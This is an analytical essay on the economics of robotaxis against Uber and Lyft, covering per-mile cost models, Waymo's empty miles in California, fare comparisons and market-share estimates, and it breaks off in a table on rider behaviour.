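# Would a large driverless fleet give its owner a lasting advantage over Uber and Lyft, and force them into a race for capital they would lose?

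## What is the claim, and how do ride-hailing companies make money?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft sell car rides through a phone app. Most drivers use cars that the company does not own, and the company keeps part of each fare. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver inside. Drivers' pay is the largest cost of an ordinary ride, so a firm with thousands of robotaxis might be able to charge low fares that a company with human drivers could never match. That firm might then gain a lasting advantage, and Uber and Lyft might have to spend enormous sums trying to keep up and still fail.

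The best-known version of this worry came from inside Uber. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, described it to Biz Carson in an August 2016 interview, *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*. That day, Uber announced free rides in self-driving test cars in Pittsburgh, with two engineers in the front seats. It had also just bought Otto, a start-up working on self-driving trucks. Kalanick was sure that self-driving cars would come, because they would save so many lives, save so much time and make the air so much cleaner, and because Google and others were already working on them, but he thought it was still open who would get there first. He said Uber had to be "tied for first at the least", because a rival that got there alone would roll out a much cheaper or much better network, and Uber would not survive.

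Jeff Holden, Uber's head of product, had supplied a missing premise two months earlier, when he told a conference that self-driving technology would not be "evenly distributed" and that whichever company developed it would have an edge. Kokalitcheva (2016) noted in *Here's Why Uber Is So Aggressive and In a Hurry* that Holden was a little softer than his boss. He said Uber might not need to be the absolute first, but he thought it would be bad to come last, or to miss being first with autonomous cars on a large scale. Lyft disagreed, arguing that the market had room for more than one company.

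Kalanick's full interview is milder than its most striking line. He thought Uber's San Francisco Bay Area network might grow from about 30,000 active drivers to a million cars. He still expected it to include 50,000 to 100,000 human drivers, more than Uber had there at the time, to cover places and conditions that autonomous cars could not handle. He also did not know who would own the fleet. The claim that incumbents would lose a race for capital therefore goes beyond what he said and needs separate support. His timing was also wrong. He said the threat was less than a decade away, but ten years later Uber is still in business, even though it sold its own self-driving unit.

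### The argument in five steps

With the part about capital added, the argument runs like this:

1. A ride in a robotaxi costs less to provide than a ride with a human driver.
2. The first firm to run robotaxis at scale passes the saving on in lower fares, and riders switch to it.
3. Rivals cannot copy what it has done for years.
4. The incumbents (established companies, such as Uber, Lyft, Grab and Didi, whose rides mostly come from human drivers) have to spend heavily on technology and cars to match it.
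5. They raise that money on worse terms than the leader, because their business is shrinking while they ask for it, and they lose.

The threat to Uber and Lyft depends on every step in the chain. If robotaxi rides become cheaper to provide but the leader keeps its fares the same and takes the saving as profit, Uber loses few riders over price. If the saving does reach riders, but within two years a second and a third company are selling driving systems that work just as well, Uber can buy from whichever company offers the best deal, and the leader gets only two years of good profits from its head start.

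For the head start to be worth more than that, the leader needs a moat, an advantage that rivals cannot copy for years and that keeps a firm's returns above its cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. A firm can be large, popular and growing and still earn less than its cost of capital.

The claim that rivals cannot copy the leader is in some tension with the claim that they must spend heavily to try. If copying were impossible at any price, a sensible incumbent would save its money and either sell the business or retreat to trips that robotaxis cannot make. If copying were cheap, there would be no race for capital. The argument works only if a rival can catch up but at enormous expense, which is a narrower claim than Kalanick's.

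His wording also allows for the possibility that a driverless service could charge the same fare, or a higher one, and win riders because they like the ride better. An incumbent could not counter that by cutting fares alone.

### Two ways to lose a race

"A losing race for capital" can mean that Uber and Lyft spend but still fall behind the owner of the robotaxi fleet and shrink, while that owner earns high returns for a long time. Kalanick feared this outcome, which requires the owner to have a lasting advantage over competitors.

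It can also mean that every firm in the race loses, including the leader. Suppose two firms each spend $10 billion to develop a driving system and build a fleet, and their investors could have earned 10% a year elsewhere. Each firm has to make $1 billion a year to match that return. If their cars are equally good, they will compete on fares, which benefits riders, until each makes, say, $300 million a year. Both firms stay solvent and keep their cars full, but each firm's investors earn $700 million a year less than they could have elsewhere.

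Sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, make this second outcome more likely. A firm that leaves can resell its cars, but it cannot recover ten years of engineers' salaries. It therefore makes sense for the firm to keep operating as long as fares cover the daily cost of running the cars, even if they will never repay the research. A market with several such firms can stay unprofitable for years.

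The two meanings require different evidence. If the leader has a lasting advantage, it should keep lower costs or better service than its competitors even as they spend. If the race is bad for every company, the gap should close and profits should disappear. The two claims cannot both be true of the same market at the same time, so an argument that switches between them is weaker than it seems.

### Platforms and integrated operators

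Uber and Lyft use the platform model. A platform matches riders with cars it does not own, and the share of each fare it keeps after paying the driver is its take rate. The driver's pay has to cover the car, fuel and repairs as well as the driver's time. The platform therefore owns no idle cars when demand falls, and when demand rises it can attract more drivers by raising fares. This lets it grow very large with little property. Uber's *Note 13*, from its annual accounts for 2025, lists $3.0 billion of long-lived assets (equipment, buildings and leases) against revenue of $52.0 billion.

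An integrated operator develops the driving system, controls the cars and sells the rides itself. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, does this in most of its cities. Since 14 October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa can download the Waymo app and hail a ride without going through Uber or Lyft. Waymo doesn't have to pay a driver out of that fare, but it has to pay for the car even when nobody wants a ride, and it has to buy more cars to grow. In October 2026 alone, Waymo borrowed $5 billion, more than the value of all Uber's long-lived assets.

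Two features of these markets affect who wins. One is multi-homing, in which the same rider, driver or fleet uses several competing apps. In *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, Lyft's own head of rideshare tells riders to check both Uber and Lyft (Patil, 2026). He cites research on millions of New York trips in 2024, which found that the two apps' prices for identical journeys differed by 14% on average and that the cheaper app changed all the time. Multi-homing helps a newcomer with low fares attract riders quickly, but it limits how much of that gain the newcomer can keep, because riders can leave just as quickly.

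The other is the density effect. As more cars and riders share one network in a city, pickup times and empty miles (the miles a car drives without a passenger) both fall. A firm with twice as many cars as a rival in Phoenix can be quicker and have a lower cost per ride there, but this doesn't help it in Boston.

### Where a $20 fare goes

A $20 fare is close to the average. Lyft's customers paid $18.5 billion for 945.5 million rides in 2025, including bike and scooter rides, or $19.57 per ride.

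Patil divides a fare into what the driver earns, what Lyft keeps, and what goes on insurance, taxes and government fees. Lyft's fee averages about 14%, or $2.80 of the $20. Gridwise, an outside firm that analyses data from gig drivers, estimates that insurance takes more than 20% of a fare, or roughly $4, according to The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone*. That leaves about $13.20 for the driver, taxes and government fees. Most of Lyft's $2.80 goes on staff, marketing and other overheads. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that ignores interest, tax, depreciation and pay in shares, was 2.9% of what customers paid in 2025, or a little under 60 cents on this ride. Under ordinary accounting rules, Lyft made an operating loss of $188 million that year.

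Uber's accounts are harder to interpret because in some countries it counts the whole fare as revenue and pays the driver out of it. Its rides business had revenue of $29.7 billion in 2025. Subtracting the $8.7 billion of direct payments to drivers and incentives to riders recorded in *Note 13* leaves $21.0 billion. Uber announced ride bookings of $22.8 billion for the last quarter of 2024 and $27.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025 with its annual results, which suggest that riders paid roughly $100 billion over the year. Uber therefore kept about 21 cents of each dollar. It spent $13.1 billion of the $21.0 billion on insurance, card fees, customer support, staff and marketing, which left adjusted EBITDA of $7.9 billion, before $2.7 billion of overheads that Uber does not assign to any one business.

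| Part of a $20 fare | Lyft | Uber, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, taxes, tolls and government fees | $13.20 | $15.80, including discounts to riders |
| Insurance | $4.00 | in the line below |
| The platform's other costs | $2.20 | $2.60 |
| Left for the platform (adjusted EBITDA) | $0.60 | $1.60 |

These figures are rough because the Lyft column combines a 2026 fee with 2025 profits and an outside insurance estimate, and the Uber column averages American car rides with motorbike and auto rickshaw rides in other countries.

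Uber's share of American fares is disputed. *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that the company put its average share at 21% for the third quarter of 2025, and that the analyst Len Sherman's estimate is more than twice as high. Consumer Reports had volunteers book rides, matched them with a pool of drivers, and found that Uber and Lyft took between 43% and 49.5% of the fare.

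Insurance probably explains much of the difference between these numbers. In Sherman's breakdown, reported in Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, close to half of the fare goes to the driver, 20–30% to Uber's service fee, and nearly 20% to insurance and operating expenses. Uber's share is near one half if that last portion counts as its money, but much lower if it is treated as a bill that Uber merely passes on. Uber's *Weekly earnings* page defines the company's cut as the rider's payment minus the driver's earnings, excluding tips, tolls and "certain fees, taxes, and surcharges", which gives Uber some discretion over what to count. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*, which uses driver data, falls in the middle, with an average platform fee of $5.30 a trip on Uber, where the median fare was $18.01, and $3.11 on Lyft, where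 it was $14.99.

Whichever count is right, the platforms keep little of each fare that they could give up in a price war. If Uber gave up its entire $1.60, the $20 ride would cost $18.40, and Lyft could get only to $19.40. Bigger cuts would have to come from overheads, insurance, or the drivers, who can switch to another app or stay at home. The strongest argument for Kalanick's fear is that a robotaxi firm aims to eliminate driver pay, the largest line in the table, which a platform that depends on human drivers cannot do. But the firm does not save the whole $13 or so, because part of it paid for the driver's car, and the firm now has to buy the car itself.

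### Waymo and Uber in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. In early September, Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas where it operated, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. The most reliable figure for rides covers only California, where Waymo has to report to the state. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The 4 million a month in Herger's title is a nationwide estimate and looks high, since each of 4,000 cars would have to complete a ride every 43 minutes around the clock. Uber recorded 4.1 billion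 trips in the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), so it completes as many trips in less than two minutes as Waymo does in California in a day. But Uber's total is worldwide and includes deliveries, which brought in nearly half of its bookings at the end of 2025, while Waymo competes with Uber in only a handful of American cities.

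## How much cheaper is a ride without a driver?

Human drivers account for 50–70% of the cost of a ride on a service like Uber, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*. A robotaxi firm doesn't pay drivers, but it has to pay for the car and for people to clean, charge and park it and help it when it gets stuck. Every robotaxi service was still losing money when the article came out in late 2025.

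The car is the largest of the new costs. Estimates for Waymo's generation of cars at the time ranged from $130,000 to $200,000 each, although sensors are getting much cheaper. American lidars, which measure distance with lasers, once cost $100,000 and now cost little more than $1,000.

Remote assistance, in which staff at a distance help a car that is unsure what to do, is cheap. Hubbard found in California's data that Waymo's cars there needed it 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. If each stop takes five minutes of a worker's time and the worker costs $40 an hour, a stop costs $3.33, which works out to 13 cents a ride and less than 2 cents a mile. Even if the staff spend two thirds of every shift waiting, the cost is only about 5 cents a mile.

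Driverless cars should cost less to insure than human-driven ones. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which The Economist cites, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than average human drivers. Premiums have fallen by less. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai pays about 40% as much per car as the owner of a human-driven taxi does, down from about 50% in 2025, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

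Mapping and the other work of opening a new American city cost an additional $15–30 million, according to *Here at Last*, a study by the consultancy BCG (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger et al., 2026).

### The formula

The number that matters is the cost per paid mile, because only miles with a passenger aboard bring in money:

**cost per paid mile = (yearly fixed cost per car ÷ yearly miles driven + running cost per mile) ÷ share of miles with a passenger**

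Fixed costs, such as the car and its parking space, stay the same however far the car drives. Running costs, such as electricity and tyres, rise with every mile. The division at the end accounts for miles driven without a passenger, so if half a car's miles are empty, each paid mile has to cover the cost of two.

### One robotaxi, worked through

This example uses a Waymo car in California that costs $150,000. Live in the Future, a blog that has tried to reconstruct these costs, spreads the price over four years, following a Bank of America analysis from November 2025. Waymo does not publish how many of its cars are in California. If the number is about 2,200, a little over half of its national fleet, the miles it reported to the state average roughly 60,000 a year per car, and each car gives roughly 20 rides a day. Passengers were aboard for 52.1% of the reported miles.

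Waymo doesn't publish its other costs either, so several lines in this table are assumptions.

| Cost of one car | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on the car and sensors | $37,500 | $150,000 over four years |
| Return on the money tied up in it | $7,500 | 10% of its average value, $75,000 |
| Insurance | $7,000 | Assumed; a little under half the human-driven cost per paid mile below |
| Depot, parking, cleaning and staff | $20,000 | Assumed |
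| Electricity, tyres and repairs | $15,000 | Assumed, 25 cents a mile |
| Remote assistance | $3,000 | 5 cents a mile, as above |
| Total | $90,000 | |

Dividing $90,000 by 60,000 miles gives $1.50 per mile driven. Dividing that by 0.521 gives **$2.88 per paid mile**, or about $12 for the average Californian ride of 4.25 miles. This leaves out engineers' salaries and the costs of opening in new cities and running an app.

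### The same sum with a driver

In 2024, the IRS let people deduct 67 cents a mile for business driving, a figure cited in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on managing robotaxi batteries. The rate is meant to cover the full cost of an ordinary car, including its loss of value. If a driver wants to earn $15 an hour after those expenses and covers 20 miles in an hour, including waiting time, the driver's time adds 75 cents a mile.

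Human drivers have empty miles too. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) cites an earlier study that found more than 40% of Uber and Lyft miles were empty. If passengers are aboard for 60% of the miles, the car and driver cost ($0.67 + $0.75) ÷ 0.60, or $2.37 per paid mile. The platform also buys commercial insurance, which costs about a fifth of the fare. Allowing 50 cents a mile for that brings the total to **$2.87**.

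That is a tie, but partly by luck, because if the driver wants $20 an hour, the human ride costs $3.28 and the robotaxi is 12% cheaper. Still, $2.87 is within the $2–3 a mile that Augustin Wegscheider of BCG gave The Economist for traditional ride-hailing.

The driver's time accounts for only $1.25 of the $2.87, or 44%. The driver's time and car together account for 83%. The Economist's range of 50–70% lies between the two, but a robotaxi would not save all of that, because buying and financing it costs $1.44 per paid mile in this example, more than the driver's time.

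### Where the two costs cross

Changing one input at a time shows how fragile the tie is.

| Change to the example | Robotaxi, per paid mile |
|---|---|
| None | $2.88 |
| Car costs $200,000 | $3.36 |
| Car costs $50,000 | $1.92 |
| Car lasts three years | $3.28 |
| Car lasts six years | $2.48 |
| Car drives 40,000 miles a year | $4.03 |
| Car drives 80,000 miles a year | $2.30 |
| Passengers aboard for 70% of miles | $2.14 |

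Utilization matters at least as much as the price of the car. To match a human driver on cost, Waymo could pay up to about $69,000 per car if each drove 40,000 miles a year, or about $229,000 if each drove 80,000. The higher figure is optimistic because each car would have to last 320,000 miles over four years and find enough riders late at night and in the middle of the day. A firm that buys extra cars for the busiest hours lowers its average mileage per car.

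A cheaper car alone cannot cause the kind of price collapse that Kalanick feared. Even if Waymo got its cars for free, its other costs would be $1.44 per paid mile, half the cost of the human-driven ride. Going lower requires several improvements together. A ride would cost $1.27 per paid mile, or 44% of the human-driven cost, if the car cost $50,000, drove 80,000 miles a year and carried passengers for 65% of them. I see no engineering reason why Waymo couldn't achieve that combination, but the share of its miles driven with passengers has recently been falling.

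### California's empty miles

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Total miles rose 18% while the number of rides fell 3%. Cars now drive about 3.9 miles without a rider for each ride, which averages 4.25 miles.

The share of miles driven with a passenger fell from 58.9% to 52.1%. If the cost of driving a mile stays the same, this change alone raises the cost per paid mile by 13%. In the worked example, the cost rises from $2.55 to $2.88, which eliminates the robotaxi's cost advantage over the human driver.

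The 13% applies only if Waymo added cars along with the miles. If the same cars drove around more when they could have parked, the extra miles cost only electricity, tyres, repairs and remote help. At 30 cents a mile, that is about 35 cents a ride, or 3%.

Hubbard offers three possible causes, and the data cannot distinguish between them. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, which was weak in July and August. Waymo may have been sending cars into new territory, since California's Public Utilities Commission approved its request to expand on 14 August, halfway through the quarter (CPUC, 2026). Or the cars may have been in the wrong places while Waymo gradually returned to freeways after a pause of more than two months. The last two causes should be temporary. The first could persist, because Waymo plans to have five times as many cars by the end of 2027 and will need ridership to grow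 as quickly.

The longer record is not very encouraging either. Abdelhalim analysed 86 million miles of Waymo's driving in California between August 2023 and December 2025 and found a passenger aboard for 53.6% of them. The share began at 36% and climbed as the service grew, but from mid-2025 it stayed between 55% and 57%. Through the density effect, growth reduced the share of miles that cars drove on the way to pickups and cut the average wait between passengers to about 18 minutes. But the miles that cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend as the network became denser.

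So far, Waymo's share of empty miles is about the same as the estimate for Uber and Lyft, or somewhat higher. This surprised people who had expected software to be much better than drivers at avoiding empty trips. David Zipper, a contributing writer at Bloomberg, told Streetsblog SF (2026) that industry insiders had assured him empty mileage would become very low.

### Estimates from 75 cents to $16 a mile

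Published estimates of the cost of a robotaxi differ by a factor of more than twenty, and none is based on a company's full accounts.

The oldest estimates come from academics who had no commercial driverless service to study. *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications* (2019) collects several simulations of shared driverless fleets. The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020) reports a less hopeful calculation that added up financing, licensing, insurance, maintenance and energy. More recent figures come from consultants and investment researchers, including Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*.

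| Who made the estimate | Cost per mile | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|
| Academic simulations in the 2019 review | $0.75–1.00 | Projection |
| Researchers in The Truth About Cars | At least $1.58 | Projection |
| Sacra | $1.40 for Waymo, $0.81 for Tesla | Outside estimate |
| Wegscheider of BCG, in The Economist | $7–9 | Outside estimate of costs in 2025 |
| Hagenmaier and colleagues, also BCG | $8–16 at first, $1.29 by 2035 | Outside estimate, then projection |
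| McKinsey, in The Economist | Below $2 after a decade | Projection |

The two BCG ranges barely overlap, even though Wegscheider worked on both. The second is $5–10 per kilometre in the original and may cover newer and smaller services.

Sacra's $1.40 is close to the $1.50 per mile driven in the worked example. BCG's figures are several times higher, probably because they include overheads that a small fleet has to spread over few rides. If those overheads are $5 per paid mile, they total about $625 million a year for 4,000 cars like the one in the example. If Waymo had 20,000 cars and the overheads did not grow, they would fall to $1 per paid mile. This fits the BCG study's estimate that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars, spread over 10 to 15 cities, to break even on operations. Even with overheads that low, a fleet of that size would need cheaper or fuller cars to beat a human driver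 on total cost.

McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* projects that in some places a robotaxi trip could eventually cost 40–50% as much as a trip with a driver. The favourable combination above reaches that level only if overheads are excluded.

The boldest numbers are for Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater designed as a robotaxi. *Physical AI Unit Economics* (2026) reports Tesla's target cost of $30,000 per car and gives a projected payback time of about three months. With a $30,000 car, the worked example comes to $1.73 per paid mile, well below the cost with a human driver. The payback time is much harder to believe. At the example's mileage, a car covers about 7,800 paid miles in three months, so it would have to make $3.84 of profit on each one. That is more than the full cost per mile of a ride with a human driver, and Tesla could hardly earn it while also cutting fares.

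*Robotaxis Are Here*, by Pueyo and Djian, starts with a cost of 25 cents a mile for running an Uber driver's car and doubles it to allow for self-driving technology, which gives 50 cents for Waymo. But 25 cents is far below both the tax service's 67 cents and the paper's own figure of 65–70 cents for an ordinary private car. At Waymo's current occupancy, 50 cents per mile driven would be 96 cents per paid mile. The paper also repeats a forecast by the investment firm ARK that Tesla will charge riders 25 cents a mile. In the worked example, that fare would not cover running costs even if the car were free and never drove empty.

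### Profit per car in China

Chinese companies have disclosed figures that are closer to measured costs. Pony.ai announced that its newest cars in Shenzhen broke even in February 2026, each averaging 23 orders and net revenue of 338 yuan (about $50) a day. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* counts wear on the car and its self-driving equipment, charging, maintenance, remote operations, insurance, labour, parking and network infrastructure. The worked example counts nearly the same costs for the American car, and they total $247 a day.

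Some of the gap comes from the vehicle. Pony.ai says it cut the cost of the parts in its self-driving system by 70% from the previous generation. Its rival Baidu's purpose-built car, the RT6, costs less than $30,000, and the company says it broke even per car in Wuhan in late 2024, according to AlphaSense's *Baidu Inc Earnings*. With a $30,000 car, the American example still costs $148 a day. Hagenmaier and colleagues put operating costs in China 30–50% below those elsewhere, because technology and service workers are cheaper there. Fares are also low, at about $2.20 an order for Pony.ai in Shenzhen. The Chinese figures therefore show that a robotaxi can cover its own costs on very little revenue, but not that it would in San Francisco.

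February was also a favorable month because it included the Chinese New Year holiday, when Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen averaged 26 paid orders a day. Its whole Chinese fleet averaged 15 a day for most of 2025, which would bring in only about 220 yuan per car at the same revenue per order. But the holiday does not fully explain the difference, since daily revenue and orders per car in Shenzhen reached new highs in March, according to Caixin Global (2026).

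Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) points out that Pony.ai's definition of breaking even excludes head-office research, the launch of new cities and expansion abroad. Those costs still far exceed what the cars earn. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating loss of $68.7 million and spent $60.1 million on research and development, some of it for driverless trucks. Spread over its 2,768 robotaxis, the research alone cost about $236 per car per day, nearly five times what a car in Shenzhen took in. Pony.ai would need about 65,000 cars to bring that down to $10 a day.

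## Have driverless services undercut human-driven rides where both operate?

Waymo has not undercut human-driven rides. It charged more than Uber and Lyft in both large fare comparisons that include it, and it still won a sizeable share of rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Tesla charges far less, but it has few cars, and its employees were still driving them in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the best data comes from. The clearest case of undercutting was in Wuhan, China, in 2024.

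### Why a cheaper ride need not mean a lower fare

A firm's costs set a floor under its fares. Above that floor, the best fare depends on how much riders will pay and how many cars the firm has to fill.

Suppose a robotaxi firm has 100 cars in a city, each able to give 20 rides a day, and Uber charges $17 for a typical trip. Each ride costs the firm $3 in electricity, tyres and other running expenses. At $20, 2,000 people a day would choose the robotaxi because they like having the car to themselves. Each $4 cut in the fare would attract another 1,000 people a day.

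| Fare | People who want a ride | Daily takings after running costs, 100 cars | The same, 200 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2,000 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| $16 | 3,000 | $26,000 | $39,000 |
| $12 | 4,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |

With 100 cars, the firm earns the most by charging $20, which is more than Uber charges. If it cut the fare to $16, it would attract 1,000 more riders it couldn't serve and earn $4 less on every ride it already sells. With 200 cars, half the fleet's capacity would go unused at $20, so the firm earns more by undercutting Uber at $16. A $12 fare would fill every car but earn less than $16 does. Even a firm with idle cars would therefore keep its fare well above its running costs, unless a rival forced it lower.

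The firm might also choose not to add a second hundred cars. In the worked example for California, a car costs about $197 a day in wear, financing, insurance and depot space before it carries any riders. A hundred more would cost $19,700 a day and bring in only $5,000 more, so the firm would do better to send them to another city. Waymo was doing roughly this in late 2025, when The Economist described it as putting a fairly small number of cabs in each of several markets to keep them busy. By September 2026 it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver, according to a Bloomberg breakdown cited by Herger.

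Undercutting is most likely to start by accident, when a firm buys cars for growth that comes later than expected. It has already paid for the cars, so any fare above running costs is better than leaving them parked. Waymo may be approaching that point in California. Hubbard found that the miles its cars drove there with no ride assigned rose 50% in the third quarter of 2026, while rides fell slightly.

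In June, Waymo (2026) launched Premier, an invitation-only membership with a monthly fee. Members get priority when the app assigns cars, which is worth paying for only if other people are waiting, so cars were still scarce at least some of the time. Members also get 10% of each fare back as credit, which gives the heaviest users a discount without changing the advertised fare.

### Waymo's fares in the Bay Area

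Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, has published two studies of Waymo's fares, one covering April 2025 and one covering 27 November 2025 to 1 January 2026. For the later study, it simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the Bay Area and recorded the fares and pickup times each service offered. TechCrunch compared the averages from the two studies.

| Average fare | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Change |
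|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −3.6% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% |

Waymo still charged more than Uber and Lyft, but the gap narrowed. Its average fare went from 31% to 13% above Uber's, and from 41% to 27% above Lyft's, mostly because average fares rose at the two companies with human drivers. Uber's increase accounts for $1.89 of the $2.63 drop in the difference between its average fare and Waymo's.

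The remaining price gap depends on whether one compares average or median fares. Obi (2026) also gave median fares of $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft, so the median Waymo fare was still 15% higher than Uber's and 33% higher than Lyft's. These quotes exclude tips, which many riders give human drivers. At the average fares, a 13% tip makes an Uber as expensive as a Waymo.

Some of the change between the two studies could be seasonal, since the later one ran through Thanksgiving and Christmas. But Uber's fares were rising almost everywhere. Gridwise found that Uber's median US fare rose 10.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and Lyft's rose 7.1%, partly because riders were taking more premium rides. Fares rose by about as much in the Bay Area, which has more Waymo cars than anywhere else. If Uber had been cutting fares to compete with Waymo, its fares there should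 have risen much less than in the rest of the country.

Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, explained Waymo's small fare cut by saying the "novelty is wearing off" in the Bay Area. She expects Waymo to have to price more competitively from now on. Over the same months, the wait for a Waymo rose from 4.3 minutes to 5.7, compared with 3.2 for an Uber. That suggests Waymo was not yet short of riders when it cut fares, though a larger service area can also lengthen waits.

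If the average Californian ride brings in close to $19.69, Waymo takes about $7 or $8 more than the $12 that the ride costs in the worked example. Waymo spends that money and much more on engineers' salaries and other overheads, but it clearly has not been passing on to riders whatever it saves on drivers. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that a ride with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could also cost more than an Uber.

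### Tesla's low fares

Tesla looks much more like the rival Kalanick feared. Its average fare in Obi's later data was $8.17, about half what Uber, Lyft and Waymo charged for comparable routes, according to Sherwood News. Its prices hardly ever rose at busy times.

But these rides had a human driver. Tesla had no permit to run a commercial driverless service in California, so its employees drove the cars with its self-driving software switched on. Tesla was paying drivers while charging half price, so its fares reflect how much money it was willing to lose on a small service and are very weak evidence of what a driverless ride costs. TechCrunch cited a crowdsourced count of about 168 cars, not all active at once, and the average wait was more than 15 minutes. For a rider who values time at $40 an hour, waiting 12 minutes longer than for an Uber cancels about $8 of the $9.30 saving. Robotaxis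 could become the cheapest option over time because they can work long hours and save on labour, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

On 7 March 2026, Tesla raised its base fare in Austin from $1 to $3.25 and kept the charge per mile at $1, so a five-mile trip went from $6 to $8.25. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026) put the fleet at about 89 cars, with waits of 10 to 15 minutes, and described the increase as a way to manage demand. Long waits for so few cars normally mean that the fare is too low. Later that month, The Driven (2026) reported increases of up to 40% but said Tesla was still cheaper than Waymo or Uber.

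The evidence on Tesla's rides without anyone at the wheel is mostly anecdotal. On the day the service opened in Dallas, one rider paid $6.15 for 2.25 miles when Waymo was quoting $13.93. Hareyan's *Day One Data From Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas* calls this gap structural rather than promotional, but one opening-day fare is not enough to tell which it is. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi vs. Uber* reports a September 2026 Cybercab ride at $1.41 a mile. That is less than the $1.73 per paid mile that a $30,000 car costs in the worked example. Tesla may have lower costs than the example assumes, or it may be selling rides at a loss to attract customers, as Uber and Lyft once did.

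### How much of the market Waymo has

Waymo grew quickly in San Francisco despite its higher fares. When it began charging for driverless rides there in August 2023, Uber had 66% of the market and Lyft 34%. By the end of 2024, Uber had 55%, Lyft had 22% and Waymo had caught up with Lyft, according to Donnelly, who blogs about cities. Lyft had lost about a third of its share and Uber about a sixth. These figures count only trips that began and ended inside Waymo's service area, which excludes airport rides, for example.

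YipitData, a research firm that estimates companies' sales from sources such as emailed receipts, tracked the same change in gross bookings, the total customers pay. Underscore_SF reported that Waymo had passed Lyft in San Francisco on this measure by April 2025. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) put Waymo's share at 27%.

A year later, the estimates were lower. Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (August 2026) cites YipitData estimates that robotaxis had 15% of spending on rides in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix, although its headline gives a figure of up to 19%. The newer estimates probably cover a much wider area, including suburbs where Waymo has few cars or none. Waymo almost certainly did not lose nearly half its San Francisco share in that time. Its paid trips in California rose from roughly 122,000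 a week at the end of 2024 to 315,000 in June 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

Regulatory filings offer a check that doesn't rely on a panel of shoppers. Uber and Lyft give 25 to 27 million rides a month in California, according to figures from the state regulator that Donnelly cites. Waymo gave 1 million in September 2025, a little under 4% of the three companies' total. In September 2026 it gave just over 1.5 million, or between 5% and 6% if Uber and Lyft carried about as many people as before. These figures are consistent with YipitData's 15% if the San Francisco and Los Angeles markets it measured account for about two fifths of the state's ride-hailing trips, which seems plausible if YipitData left out the outer parts of both regions.

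The state filings also show that growth has slowed. September's rides were 50% above the year before, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above April's. The rate dropped to about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, coinciding with Waymo's pause on freeways. Road to Autonomy still projects more than 2 million rides a month in California by the first quarter of 2027, which would require about 30% growth from September. That is possible because Waymo now has permission to operate across 18 counties, but it will be hard at a premium price if the early enthusiasts have already signed up.

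### Rides taken from Uber and rides that are new

Uber and Lyft may have lost less than 22% of their rides to Waymo, even though Waymo has a 22% share, because some people may take a Waymo instead of driving, walking or catching a bus. If Waymo had taken no rides from them in San Francisco, the market inside its service area would have had to grow by 28% between August 2023 and the end of 2024. That would be fast growth, but the city was still recovering from the pandemic.

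The most direct evidence comes from individual riders' receipts. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracks 268 existing Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix who first tried Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. It compares their rides in the first half of 2025 with their rides in the first half of 2026. The comparison group was 9,493 Uber riders in the same places who never used Waymo.

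| | Took up Waymo | Never used Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per person, first half of 2025 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| Rides per person, first half of 2026 | 25.3 | 11.4 |
| Change in Uber trips | −13.8% | −13.2% |

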